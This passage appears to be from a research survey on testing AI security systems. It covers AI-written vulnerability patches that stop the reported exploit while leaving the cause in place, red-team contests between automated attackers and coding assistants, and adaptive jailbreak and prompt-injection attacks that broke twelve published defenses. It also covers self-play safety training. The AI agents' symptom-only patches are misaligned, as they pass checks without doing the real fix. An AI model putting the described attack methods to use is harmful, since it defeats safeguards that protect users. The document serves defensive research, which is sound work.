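On average, about a fifth of the patches that had stopped the original exploit failed against the extra ones. Almost a third of the rest then failed the behavior checks. Although the AIxCC systems ran on recent models here, the general-purpose agents still beat them, partly because the older systems have fixed workflows designed around weaker models.

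A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows why the extra exploits are needed. When a program calls a function with 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. Because of one wrong number, it sometimes didn't, and a later stage tried to read a list that wasn't there. The developers corrected the number. An agent instead added a check where the program crashed, which stopped the reported exploit. But the same mistake still caused an illegal read through a different operation, and some inputs that had never caused a crash produced wrong results without any warning.

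The most common faulty repair guarded the symptom with an incomplete local check. This was true of 41 of the 81 patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol that stopped the original exploit but failed a later check. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw only improved that agent's score from 59.2% to 61.5%.

These percentages should not be applied to software flaws in general, because Shen and colleagues picked cases where the crash is a poor guide to the cause. But the exploits were easier to withstand than a real opponent's might be, because the fuzzers attacked the original program, while a real opponent can study the patch and look for gaps in it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a future contest in which systems attack each other's patches.

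Real attackers return to flaws that vendors thought they had fixed. Maddie Stone of Google Project Zero reported in June 2022 that attackers had exploited 18 previously unknown flaws so far that year, and that at least nine were variants of flaws vendors had already patched. In some of these cases, the vendor had blocked the exploit's path without fixing the cause. The count includes only detected attacks, so the share among all attacks could be different.

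### Does the program still do its job?

Testing a patch against more exploits can't reveal that it stops attacks by breaking a feature. Shen and colleagues found, for instance, that the Trail of Bits system stopped an overflow in the network analyzer nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. A project's existing tests should catch such damage, but they often don't cover the affected code.

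Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much these tests miss. They had three generations of Claude models patch 112 old bugs from 84 projects. Besides the exploit and the existing tests, they ran the tests the developers had written for their own fix.

| Model | Stops the exploit | Passes existing tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
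|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Almost every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests did little to separate good repairs from bad ones. In one case, a PHP function crashed when it received a number and an empty list. A defensive patch made the function reject any mix of data types. But PHP is meant to accept a number together with a digit stored as text, and the developers' new test checked for this.

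A third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the exploit failed the developers' tests. Across the three models, the pass rate on those tests rose by 17 percentage points, compared with 12 for stopping the exploit, so the gap between the two measures narrowed, though it is still large. These results, from Le and colleagues, are more favorable than their conclusion that newer models are getting better at suppressing symptoms and improve "only marginally" on the developers' tests.

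Failing a developer's test also doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) rechecked 90 patches for the web framework Django, of which 60 had failed an expanded set of tests and 30 had passed. Eight of the patches that failed were actually correct. In seven of those cases, the test required a detail of the official fix, such as the wording of a message, that the bug report never mentioned. Three of the patches that passed were wrong because they mishandled an input that the tests didn't cover.

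Shen and colleagues took a different approach: they ran the agent's version of a program and a carefully checked reference repair on the same harmless inputs and compared the outputs. Without this comparison, their agents would have scored 8.1 points higher on average. It rejected 18 patches by Codex that had passed the other checks, and a manual review found that all 18 were wrong. Even so, about 7% of the patches by Codex and Team Atlanta's system that passed every check left part of the cause in place.

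Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), built from bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found, also combines further fuzzing with a comparison against a verified fix. The comparison checks the internal state of individual functions. Shen and colleagues object that it may reject good patches, because two correct repairs can reach the same output through different internal states. They add that one ordinary fuzzing run rarely produces new exploits for the flaw being patched, which is consistent with their own medians of four and 33.

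Both benchmarks include a correct repair to compare with, but someone patching a new flaw doesn't have one. *SlicePatch* therefore uses a fuzzer to look for inputs on which the patched and original programs respond differently. This can reveal lost functionality, but it can also flag a good repair, since a fix like the one in mruby is supposed to change some results. A person or a model then has to decide which differences are intended.

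### Fuzzing the repaired program

Besides allowing comparison with the original, fuzzing after a repair can catch bugs that the patch introduced. Zhu and Böhme (2021), in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, examined about 23,000 bug reports from OSS-Fuzz and found that 77% concerned regressions, which are bugs introduced by code changes. Most of those changes were presumably ordinary development, so the figure doesn't measure how often security patches add bugs. It does suggest that a program needs retesting after any edit, even if it was clean before.

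In AIxCC, only Shellphish fuzzed all its patched programs, for five minutes each. Fuzzing Brain fuzzed for 25 seconds, and only when a patch was for a flaw it had not proved. Neither time is long by OSS-Fuzz standards. Longer fuzzing would probably still have missed the faulty AIxCC patch that produced wrong colors in AVIF images, because sanitizers don't check whether the output is right. In Shen and colleagues' tests, 95.7% of patches on average caused no new sanitizer errors on harmless inputs, but only 75.5% produced the right output.

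### Asking a model to review

Language models can judge whether a patch addresses the cause of a flaw, which crash tests cannot do. Three AIxCC teams used them this way. The most encouraging result since then comes from Team Atlanta, which gave GPT-5.3 Codex several plausible patches for the same flaw, written by different agents, and asked it to choose the best. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, the patches it chose were correct more often than any single agent's for nearly every number of candidates from three to ten, and as often as the best agent's for the rest. Adding more than three candidates did not reliably improve the results.

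For a model, choosing among candidate patches is easier than judging one patch alone. Team Atlanta suspects the contrast helps, because a clean repair stands out next to a convoluted one. However, if every candidate is wrong, the model still has to choose one of them.

*Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) cites a test in which a model's verdicts on single patches matched a careful human reading in 85% of cases. How good that is depends on the share of patches that are correct. If four out of five are correct, a reviewer that approves every patch will agree with the human 80% of the time.

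*SecProbe* (2026) used automatic judges to choose which patches an expert would review. Two judges rated 353 patches from 0 to 100, and the expert examined the 41 on which their scores differed by more than 20 points. The expert found 29 of those incomplete, so disagreement between the judges was a useful sign of an incomplete patch. Among 100 patches that had passed the tests, the expert judged eight incomplete. Eight is probably a minimum, because the expert would not have seen a faulty patch that both judges rated highly.

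### How common are faulty patches?

The problem predates AIxCC and also occurs outside security. Researchers in automatic program repair say a patch overfits when it passes the tests without fixing the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looked for overfitting in 877 plausible patches from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in Python projects. In automatically generated tests, 260 of the patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. The researchers read 77 of these and judged 22 wrong, four correct and 51 uncertain.

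From this they estimated that 11% of all the plausible patches were wrong. The estimate applies the rate of 22 in 77 to all 260 patches, then adds 23 that only the developers' full set of tests had caught. If all the uncertain patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. Either figure could be too low, because neither check flagged another 594 patches, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that these would need further evidence to be considered correct.

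*Vul4Py* (2026) reports a much better result. It gave three coding agents 100 vulnerabilities in Python projects, each with a test for the exploit and a test for the program's functions. Together, the agents produced 97 plausible patches (ones that passed the tests), and reviewers confirmed 92 of them as correct. However, even the best agent produced a plausible patch for only 43 of the vulnerabilities.

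The share of plausible patches that are wrong ranges from about 5% in *Vul4Py* to 46% for MultiRetrieval. The agents and models differ, but test quality probably explains much of the range. The Python flaws came with tests matched to each repair, while AIxCC's agents mostly had only the tests a project already included. The programming language may also matter, because a memory error in C can cause a crash far from the mistake and lead an agent to repair the wrong place.

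Retests on old public flaws can also overstate the agents' ability to repair software. When Le and colleagues left web search on, an agent looked up the published fix online. When they kept a project's version history as a further check, an agent found a matching fix there. Their standard setup disables web search and removes the history. On an earlier benchmark, Shen and colleagues classed about a quarter of the agents' patches as memorized because they closely resembled the developers' own. Some of those patches may not have been memorized, since many people would write the same one-line check.

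These errors matter more when passing patches become training data for the next model. Le and colleagues warn that every false pass then teaches the model to produce similar superficial repairs. If Opus 4.7 had been rewarded for each exploit it stopped in their experiment, a third of the rewards would have gone to patches that failed the developers' own tests.

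## Contests between automated attackers and trained defenders

A trained defender may have learned to stop only the attacks it has encountered, just as a patch may block only the reported exploit. A contest can reveal this only if some of the attackers are new to the defender.

### Scripted attackers in the CAGE challenges

In the CAGE challenges, entrants train a program to defend a simulated computer network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first three editions. The first two used a small company network, and the third used a network of drones. The organizers write the attackers as fixed scripts, and entrants can practice against them.

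According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), each defender plays games of 30, 50 and 100 steps against three attackers without being told which one it faces. Two of them, B-line and Meander, attack, while the third, SleepAgent, does nothing. The winners of the first edition trained one policy against B-line, another against Meander, and a third only to choose between them. This was a sensible way to win, but against a new attacker, such a system could only choose between two policies trained against other attackers.

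A winning entry's excellent average scores don't establish that it always kept the operational server safe. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports averages over 1,000 games per scenario, where 0 is perfect and the defender loses 10 points for each step the server is compromised. The entry averaged exactly 0 against SleepAgent and, in the longest games, −4.58 against Meander and −8.09 against B-line. The paper infers that, on average, the server is never compromised. But if B-line had held the server for five steps in one game out of ten, that would have added only 5 points to the average loss, which could easily be part of the reported 8.09.

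*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) tested defenders on attackers they had not trained on. The paper's defender represents the network as a graph of connected machines. Contest entries beat it against the contest's usual attackers, but not by much. The researchers then wrote two new attackers, Sleepy-B-Line and Sleepy-Meander, and ran their defender and a contest entry called CardiffUni against them without retraining. They conclude that the graph-based defender generalized better because it could exploit the new attackers' weaknesses. In a second test, they trained defenders against one of the two original attackers and ran them against both. The graph-based defenders did only about as well against the unfamiliar attacker as an older hierarchical defender.

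These tests involve only mild novelty. Judging by their names, the new attackers are similar to the old ones, and a scripted attacker does not adapt when the defender learns to stop it.

### Five attackers against five coding assistants

In the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge, five university teams built automated attackers, and five built coding assistants that had to resist them (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). Both the attackers and the assistants changed between rounds. All five assistants started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. Amazon built it for the contest because attackers could have practiced on a private copy of any public model.

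In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, for a total of 5,000. Each conversation had at most five prompts and five answers. The attacker succeeded if the defending assistant either wrote Python code with a security flaw of at least medium severity or helped with a cyberattack. Further successes in the same conversation did not count, so the attack success rate here is the share of conversations with at least one success.

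An automatic code analyzer looked for the flaws. If it found none, three security experts read the conversation and decided by majority vote whether the assistant had helped with an attack. Checking whether each piece of code was malicious would have been slow and error-prone, so the experts focused on the request. If the request was malicious, any code the assistant wrote in reply counted as a success for the attacker, even if it was harmless. The attack success rate therefore overstates how often the assistants produced something dangerous.

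Teams received annotated data from each tournament and could train on it before the next one. After the first tournament, attacking teams complained that 200 conversations were too few to learn a defender's weaknesses, so Amazon added 200 unscored practice conversations per pairing. Teams could not adjust their systems by hand between practice and the scored match, but an attacking system could adapt automatically.

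### The price of refusing and the price of repetition

A defender's score was

average defense success × (utility / 100)⁴,

where defense success is the percentage of conversations in which the attacker failed. Utility is the assistant's average result on harmless tasks as a percentage of the original model's, capped at 100. Like the availability term of 2016, it prevents a defender from winning by refusing everything.

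An assistant with 90% utility keeps 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its defense score. If it stops 80% of attacks, it scores 52.5, less than an assistant that stops 53% and stays as useful as the original. The accuracy multiplier in AIxCC also contained a fourth power, but the first few errors barely reduced it, whereas losing the first percentage point of utility here lowers the score by about 4%.

The rule had a large effect in the first tournament. One team stopped 87.1% of attacks, the second-best rate, but its utility was 74.66%. Its score fell to 27.06, and it placed fourth, behind a team that stopped only 50.3% of attacks but kept its utility intact.

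An attacker's score against each defender was

attack success × diversity / 100,

averaged over the five defenders. The purpose was to stop an attacker from finding one successful attack and repeating it. Because diversity enters only once, a drop to 90% costs an attacker 10%, compared with 34% for a defender whose utility drops as far.

The diversity score depended on how much wording an attacker's successful conversations shared, including the defender's answers. Attackers rarely lost much by it, scoring at least 90 in 68 of the 74 matches in which they had any success. The biggest penalty came in the third tournament, where a diversity score of 60.14 cut one attacker's success rate from 19% to 11.4%. But a high score doesn't rule out mode collapse, because an attacker can express one idea in many ways, and Sahai and colleagues note that the measure encourages attackers to paraphrase.

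Measuring utility caused a different problem. Amazon gave the teams sample tasks, and several attackers started with a harmless task of that type and gradually made their requests malicious. A defender that had learned always to help with such tasks was easy to trick this way. Amazon responded by disguising some harmless tasks with the attackers' own techniques, and by placing others after a malicious opening to see whether the assistant would keep refusing. Sahai and colleagues say this limited overfitting for a while, but that they struggled to produce new tests as fast as the attacks changed. They recommend making the attacking teams responsible for part of the utility testing.

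### Three tournaments

Averaging the published leaderboards over the five defenders gives this picture:

| | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense success | 68.8% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| Utility | 89.8% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Defender score | 48.1 | 59.9 | 69.4 |
| Conversations with help for a cyberattack | 587 | 237 | 178 |
| Conversations with vulnerable code | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |

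Defenders stopped slightly fewer attacks in the second tournament than in the first, although Sahai and colleagues conclude that the models became consistently safer with each one. The scores did rise each time, but the gain between the first two tournaments came entirely from defenders becoming much more useful.

The defenders became much better at refusing to help with cyberattacks. Some of this apparent improvement may come from the order of the checks, since the experts never saw a conversation in which the analyzer had already found a flaw. The defenders made no similar progress in avoiding vulnerable code. Attackers turned to eliciting it as refusals increased, and Sahai and colleagues think it is harder to defend against. Refusing doesn't help when the request is innocent, because the assistant has to write secure code.

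The attack success rates in the third tournament show what the averages hide. The columns are the defenders, in order of final rank:

| Attacker | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 1st | 44.5% | 65.5% | 38.5% | 61.5% | 83.5% |
| Ranked 2nd | 15.5% | 18.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% | 60.5% |
| Ranked 3rd | 7.0% | 1.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% | 35.5% |
| Ranked 4th | 3.0% | 1.0% | 22.5% | 23.5% | 35.0% |
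| Ranked 5th | 3.0% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 11.5% | 39.5% |

The second-ranked defender lost 4 of its 600 conversations with three of the attackers and 131 of its 200 with the best attacker. Testing it against only those three attackers would have made it look almost unbreakable.

In the second tournament, the five attackers were evenly matched at getting vulnerable code from the defenders, with between 244 and 315 successes each. In the third, the best attacker had 529 and the others had between 61 and 246. Defenders had apparently learned to resist four of the five. Sahai and colleagues suggest that the rankings swung widely because an attacker's successes in one tournament gave defenders more of its attacks to train on for the next. Defenders that did badly also came away with more examples. The published results can't confirm this explanation because Amazon shuffled the anonymous labels between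 tournaments. The best attacker may simply have improved more than the rest, or it may have held back some attacks earlier, which the format encouraged.

Ranking defenders by their average result is reasonable for a contest, but a real attacker will use whichever method works best. If defenders were ranked by their worst result instead, the third-ranked defender would come first and the second-ranked one would fall to fourth. The third-ranked defender's record is even better than it looks, since 119 of its 250 losses are listed as failures, presumably conversations in which its system did not answer properly. These failures count as successes for the attackers, and without them the attackers ranked third and fourth would have swapped places. The ranking therefore partly measured how reliably the defenders' software ran, as it did in AIxCC.

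### One attacker's three results

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker built at NOVA University Lisbon. The attacker scored 27.83% in the first tournament, 34.93% in the second and 12.29% in the third, where it came last.

In the first tournament, the system had four kinds of attack and no planning. For the second, the team added three more kinds and a planner that used the practice conversations to choose attacks for each defender. For the third, it refined the attacks and added a second planner to choose the topic. The 12.29% therefore came from what should have been the most advanced version.

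| Successes in 1,000 conversations | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for a cyberattack | 179 | 75 | 45 |
| Vulnerable code | 103 | 287 | 78 |

RedTWIZ got less help with cyberattacks in each successive tournament. Its score still rose in the second, its best, but only because it elicited more vulnerable code, and that gain had vanished by the third. Horal and colleagues attribute part of the fall to more resilient defenders. Better defenses in general can't explain the whole fall, because the average attacker's score dropped only 6 points, from 31 to 25, while RedTWIZ lost almost 23 and the leading attacker scored 55.86. Either the defenders had learned RedTWIZ's particular attacks, as Sahai and colleagues' explanation would predict for the previous round's runner-up, or the changes to RedTWIZ made it worse. Running the old attacker against the new defenders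 and the new attacker against the old ones would separate these explanations.

The team's laboratory tests also give a small example of how an attacker narrows. After 200 practice conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, different planners chose among seven kinds of attack for 200 more:

- Taking the attacks in rotation succeeded 78% of the time.
- A planner that usually repeated whatever had worked best used one kind for 147 of the 200 conversations and succeeded 85% of the time.
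- A planner that gave a bonus to less-tested attacks used no kind more than 57 times and succeeded 84% of the time.

Narrowing gained one percentage point at most. But on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a harder target, a third planner that gradually settled on its early successes reached 70.5%, compared with 65.5% for the planner with the bonus. An attacker rewarded only for success would have had a reason to narrow there. The team chose the bonus for its main planner because it wanted coverage and worried about overfitting to weaknesses that a defender might soon fix.

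All these rates depend on the team's own automatic judges. The judge the team chose for malicious code detected 75% of real successes, and 88% of the successes it reported were real. A more sensitive judge detected almost 99% of real successes, but more than a third of its reports were false alarms, which would have led the planner to pursue weaknesses that did not exist.

### The final, and the 2026 contest

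Four attackers and four defenders met in the final on June 26–27, 2025. After another automated tournament, eight experts attacked the defenders by hand, tested how useful they were, and reviewed a sample of the automated attacks for qualities such as novelty. The experts, who could see the leaderboard, then discussed the teams and chose the winners.

Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025) names PurpCorn-PLAN, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, as the winning defender and PurCL, from Purdue University, as the winning attacker. The runners-up were AlquistCoder, from Prague, in defense and RedTWIZ, which had finished last in the previous tournament, in attack. The announcement gives no scores. The Prague team said in Czech Technical University's *CTU's team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals* that it could not tell where the winner had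 outperformed it, because the detailed scores had not been released. It is therefore unclear whether RedTWIZ did better against the defenders this time or impressed the judges in some other way.

The 2026 edition changed several features that had caused trouble. Amazon's rules now required the assistants to build whole web applications. Defenders earned credit for making the model more useful as well as more secure, whereas the first contest had capped utility at the original level. According to Amazon's *Call for Proposals*, attackers also had to simulate harmless users, and part of their score depended on how human-like those users were and how useful the applications they built were. Requiring attackers to supply realistic users is close to what Sahai and colleagues had recommended. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six tournaments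 from March to August and a final in September. More frequent tournaments should make it easier to tell a lasting improvement from a lucky pairing, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

### Retesting twelve published defenses

Amazon's attackers were limited to a few hundred conversations per defender, five prompts per conversation, and 45 seconds to write each prompt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) removed most such limits in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using the method they thought most likely to break each one and as much computing as they needed. For most of these defenses, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program with a small budget.

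The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker used the defense's response to each attempt to choose the next one. In one version, a language model proposed attacks, and training adjusted its weights based on the attacks' scores. Another repeatedly altered the most promising attacks and kept the best, much as a coverage-guided fuzzer does with inputs.

| Type of defense | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
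|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
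| | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

For comparison, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign on the same benchmark was 2%. The defenses did not change between the two tests, so the jump from 2% to 96% shows how much the first result depended on the choice of attacks.

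The rates in the table aren't comparable across defenses, because Nasr and colleagues kept each defense's original benchmark and chose different attacks for different defenses. The rates also don't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. When attacking filters, the program could see the filter's confidence score for each attempt, which most outsiders can't. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, but they were testing whether a determined attacker could get through, so a generous budget was appropriate.

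MELON detects attacks hidden in the material a model reads. It runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions, since those must come from the material. An attacker that knew nothing about this defense succeeded 76% of the time by trial and error. Knowing the design raised the rate to 95%. Most of the attacker's success therefore came from being able to try again, and keeping the design secret would have prevented only a small part of it.

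### What people found

Nasr and colleagues also held a public online contest, in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defenses. People succeeded in every scenario. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a subset of scenarios and defenses that allowed a direct comparison, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases and the people in 100%.

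The comparison favors the people because their 100% counts every scenario that any participant broke, whereas the program was a single attacker. We can conclude that the program missed attacks that existed, but not that a typical participant outperformed it. Still, the participants often had only limited information and feedback. Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in other public contests and on social media, where skilled people regularly get past models and defenses that automated attacks had failed to break. They therefore advise developers to treat surviving an automated attack as necessary but not sufficient.

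A developer who relied on the program alone would have counted the remaining 31% of cases as safe. In Amazon's third tournament, a developer with the wrong three attackers would have made a similar mistake about the second-ranked defender. Both times, a different attacker found the missing attacks.

### Training on a fixed set of attacks

Of the twelve defenses, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the closest to the adversarial training that language-model developers use. Their designers generated the training attacks partly with hand-written rules and partly with optimization. The adaptive attacks broke all three almost completely. Against StruQ and similar defenses, most successful attempts were disguised as the developer's instructions, so the training had failed to protect against a whole type of attack.

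Amazon's defenders did better than that against most opponents, perhaps because they received fresh attacks after every tournament. But those attacks always came from the same five teams, and in the third tournament the defenders resisted four of the teams but not the fifth. More rounds would help only if the attackers kept finding new ways to attack.

Nasr and colleagues draw on the longer history of image classifiers, which attackers can fool with tiny changes to a picture. Training these classifiers on attacks computed in advance failed as soon as attackers adapted. Defenders had more success computing new attacks during training, against the current version of the model, so that it could not succeed by memorizing old ones. The resulting robustness still covered only the kinds of change that the training had searched for.

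## Self-play training in research models: the guarantee and the experiments

Self-play trains a language model on new attacks against its current version. Developers trained image classifiers in a similar way, but in self-play the attacks come from an attacker that also learns. In an early example, *MART* (2023), one model wrote new attacks on a target model over several rounds, and the researchers fine-tuned the target to answer them safely. Violations then fell by 84.7% according to a scoring model's ratings, but by only 53.7% according to human ratings.

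Unlike MART, Self-RedTeam uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. Its attacker and defender learn at the same time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also proves that such training, if it reached its ideal end point, would produce a defender that answers every prompt safely.

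### A guarantee at equilibrium

The attacker sends a prompt x, the defender returns an answer y, and a judge gives the answer a score r(x, y). An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. A bare refusal scores 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. The attacker tries to make the average score, E, as low as possible, and the defender tries to make it as high as possible:

min (over attackers) max (over defenders) E[r(x, y)]

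The game is zero-sum, since one side's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. By the theorem, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least 0 at a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender answers some prompt x₀ unsafely. An attacker could then send x₀ every time and push the average score down to −1.
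2. At equilibrium, the attacker already does at least as well as it could with any other strategy, so the average score must be −1.
3. But the defender could refuse everything and score 0. It would profit from changing its strategy, so this was not an equilibrium after all.

If one phrasing always made the bookshop's assistant reveal a book's ending, an attacker would use only that phrasing, and the assistant would do better to refuse every question.

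### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee covers only what the judge counts as unsafe. If the judge doesn't recognize a hint about the butler as a spoiler, the assistant can give that hint to every customer and still be at equilibrium.

The proof also assumes the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but a language model's answers vary. Suppose the assistant reveals the ending one time in ten when it receives x₀, and otherwise gives a safe, fairly helpful answer worth 0.5. Its average score on x₀ is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. If the assistant's best option on another prompt is to refuse, which scores 0, the attacker will always send that prompt instead. Fixing the leak on x₀ would then not raise the assistant's score, so the leak can persist at equilibrium.

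In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) note that Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees safety only on average, and they prove a stronger version for a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The stronger version rules out the leak, but a defender in training learns only from the prompts it receives, and Wen and colleagues concede that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models.

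In the first step of the proof, the attacker can switch to any prompt. A trained attacker has fewer options because it must rewrite given requests in ordinary language and keep their meaning. The results in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) show how much this matters. The paper's system, AdvGame, also trains an attacker and a defender together. PAIR and TAP, two attack programs that write readable prompts, succeeded on 45.0% and 48.8% of test requests against the original Qwen model, but on only 7.2% and 10.0% after AdvGame's training. GCG, which searches for strings of characters that need not make sense, still succeeded on 25.3% after that training. It succeeded on 23.4% against a Self-RedTeam model, so AdvGame's large advantage over Self-RedTeam on readable attacks disappeared on a type of attack that neither system had trained against.

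Liu and colleagues also train with rewards that are not part of the zero-sum game. They treat these rewards as constraints on the players and write that the guarantee still applies "verbatim". It needs a small change, because one constraint is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and step 3 uses a defender that refuses everything. Step 3 could instead use a defender that refuses only harmful requests. But the guarantee would then depend on the defender's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look suspicious, which is the hard part of defending.

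Finally, the theorem describes an equilibrium without giving any reason to think that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Chasing the latest opponent

In its simplest form, self-play trains each new version against the latest opponent. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this approach assumes that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones.

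That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose version 1 always plays rock. Version 2 learns to beat it by always playing paper, version 3 learns to always play scissors, and version 4 goes back to always playing rock. Each new version wins all its games against the previous one, so progress looks excellent, yet version 4 is identical to version 1.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that the only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move at random a third of the time. Such a player breaks even on average against any opponent. One way to avoid cycling through the moves is fictitious self-play, which *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes as training against the whole history of opponents. Once that history contains rock, paper and scissors in equal parts, no move does better against it than any other.

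A language model need not go in circles like this, because it can learn to resist role-play and hidden instructions at the same time, whereas no single move beats both rock and paper. But it might forget one defense while learning another, and its strictness could swing back and forth. An attacker free to choose its requests would keep switching between harmless questions that look suspicious, which defeat a strict model, and disguised harmful ones, which defeat a lenient model. Self-RedTeam limits this by fixing the mix of harmful and harmless requests in advance.

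Liu and colleagues report that the defender's success rate at avoiding harmful answers settled near 100% during training. But a high success rate against the current attacker doesn't rule out a cycle, since every version in the rock-paper-scissors example beats its current opponent every time. Running the final defender against saved copies of earlier attackers would be a better test.

AdvGame provides some indirect evidence that training only on the newest behavior is risky. It generates its training prompts and answers with a running average of each model's recent weights. When Paulus and colleagues used the newest weights instead, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 8.5% to 49.5% on disguised requests from the WildJailbreak collection. They suggest that the model overfits to recent changes. This is consistent with a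 model adapting too closely to its latest opponent, but ordinary training instability could have the same effect.

### How Self-RedTeam trains

In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. Training starts with 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful and half harmless. For half of each group, the model acts as the attacker and rewrites the requests. It disguises harmful requests to get them past the defender, and makes harmless ones look suspicious while keeping them harmless. The remaining requests go to the defender unchanged.

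The same model then answers as the defender. Each role reasons before it writes, and the other role doesn't see that reasoning. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

The defender gains or loses one reward for harm and another for refusal, and the attacker receives the opposite. If both rewards are worth one point, the defender's total is:

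| Prompt | Answer | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but no refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful and harmless | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The harmless prompts keep the defender from winning by refusing everything, since each needless refusal costs it two points.

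The last row shows a weakness. When the classifier labels a prompt harmless, the defender's penalty for a harmful answer is no greater than for a needless refusal, so, unlike in the theorem, a score of 0 does not guarantee a safe answer. Another reward makes this case rarer. The attacker earns it only if the classifier puts the rewritten prompt in the same category as the original request, which discourages the attacker from disguising a harmful request well enough to fool the classifier.

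Both roles also earn a reward for keeping to the required format. The two roles push the same weights in opposite directions, so Liu and colleagues rescale each role's rewards separately, which they found critical. The full method adds ordinary training on 30,000 of the original model's own answers to preserve conversational ability.

### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with its refusals removed before training. Attack success here is the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, with one attempt per prompt and no randomness in the answers.

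| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 65.4% → 22.1% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

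These are substantial improvements, though about half of the disguised WildJailbreak requests still succeeded against the two smaller Qwen models. The paper's headline figure, a safety improvement of up to 95%, appears to come from undisguised harmful requests, which the ordinary Llama model already handled well. On one set of these requests, the attack success rate against Llama fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

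Adaptive attacks remained effective too. X-Teaming, an attack program that plans a conversation over several turns, succeeded on 44 of 50 harmful goals (88%) against the original Qwen 7B and on 40 (80%) after training. PAIR's success rate against the same model fell further, from 30.5% to 18.5%.

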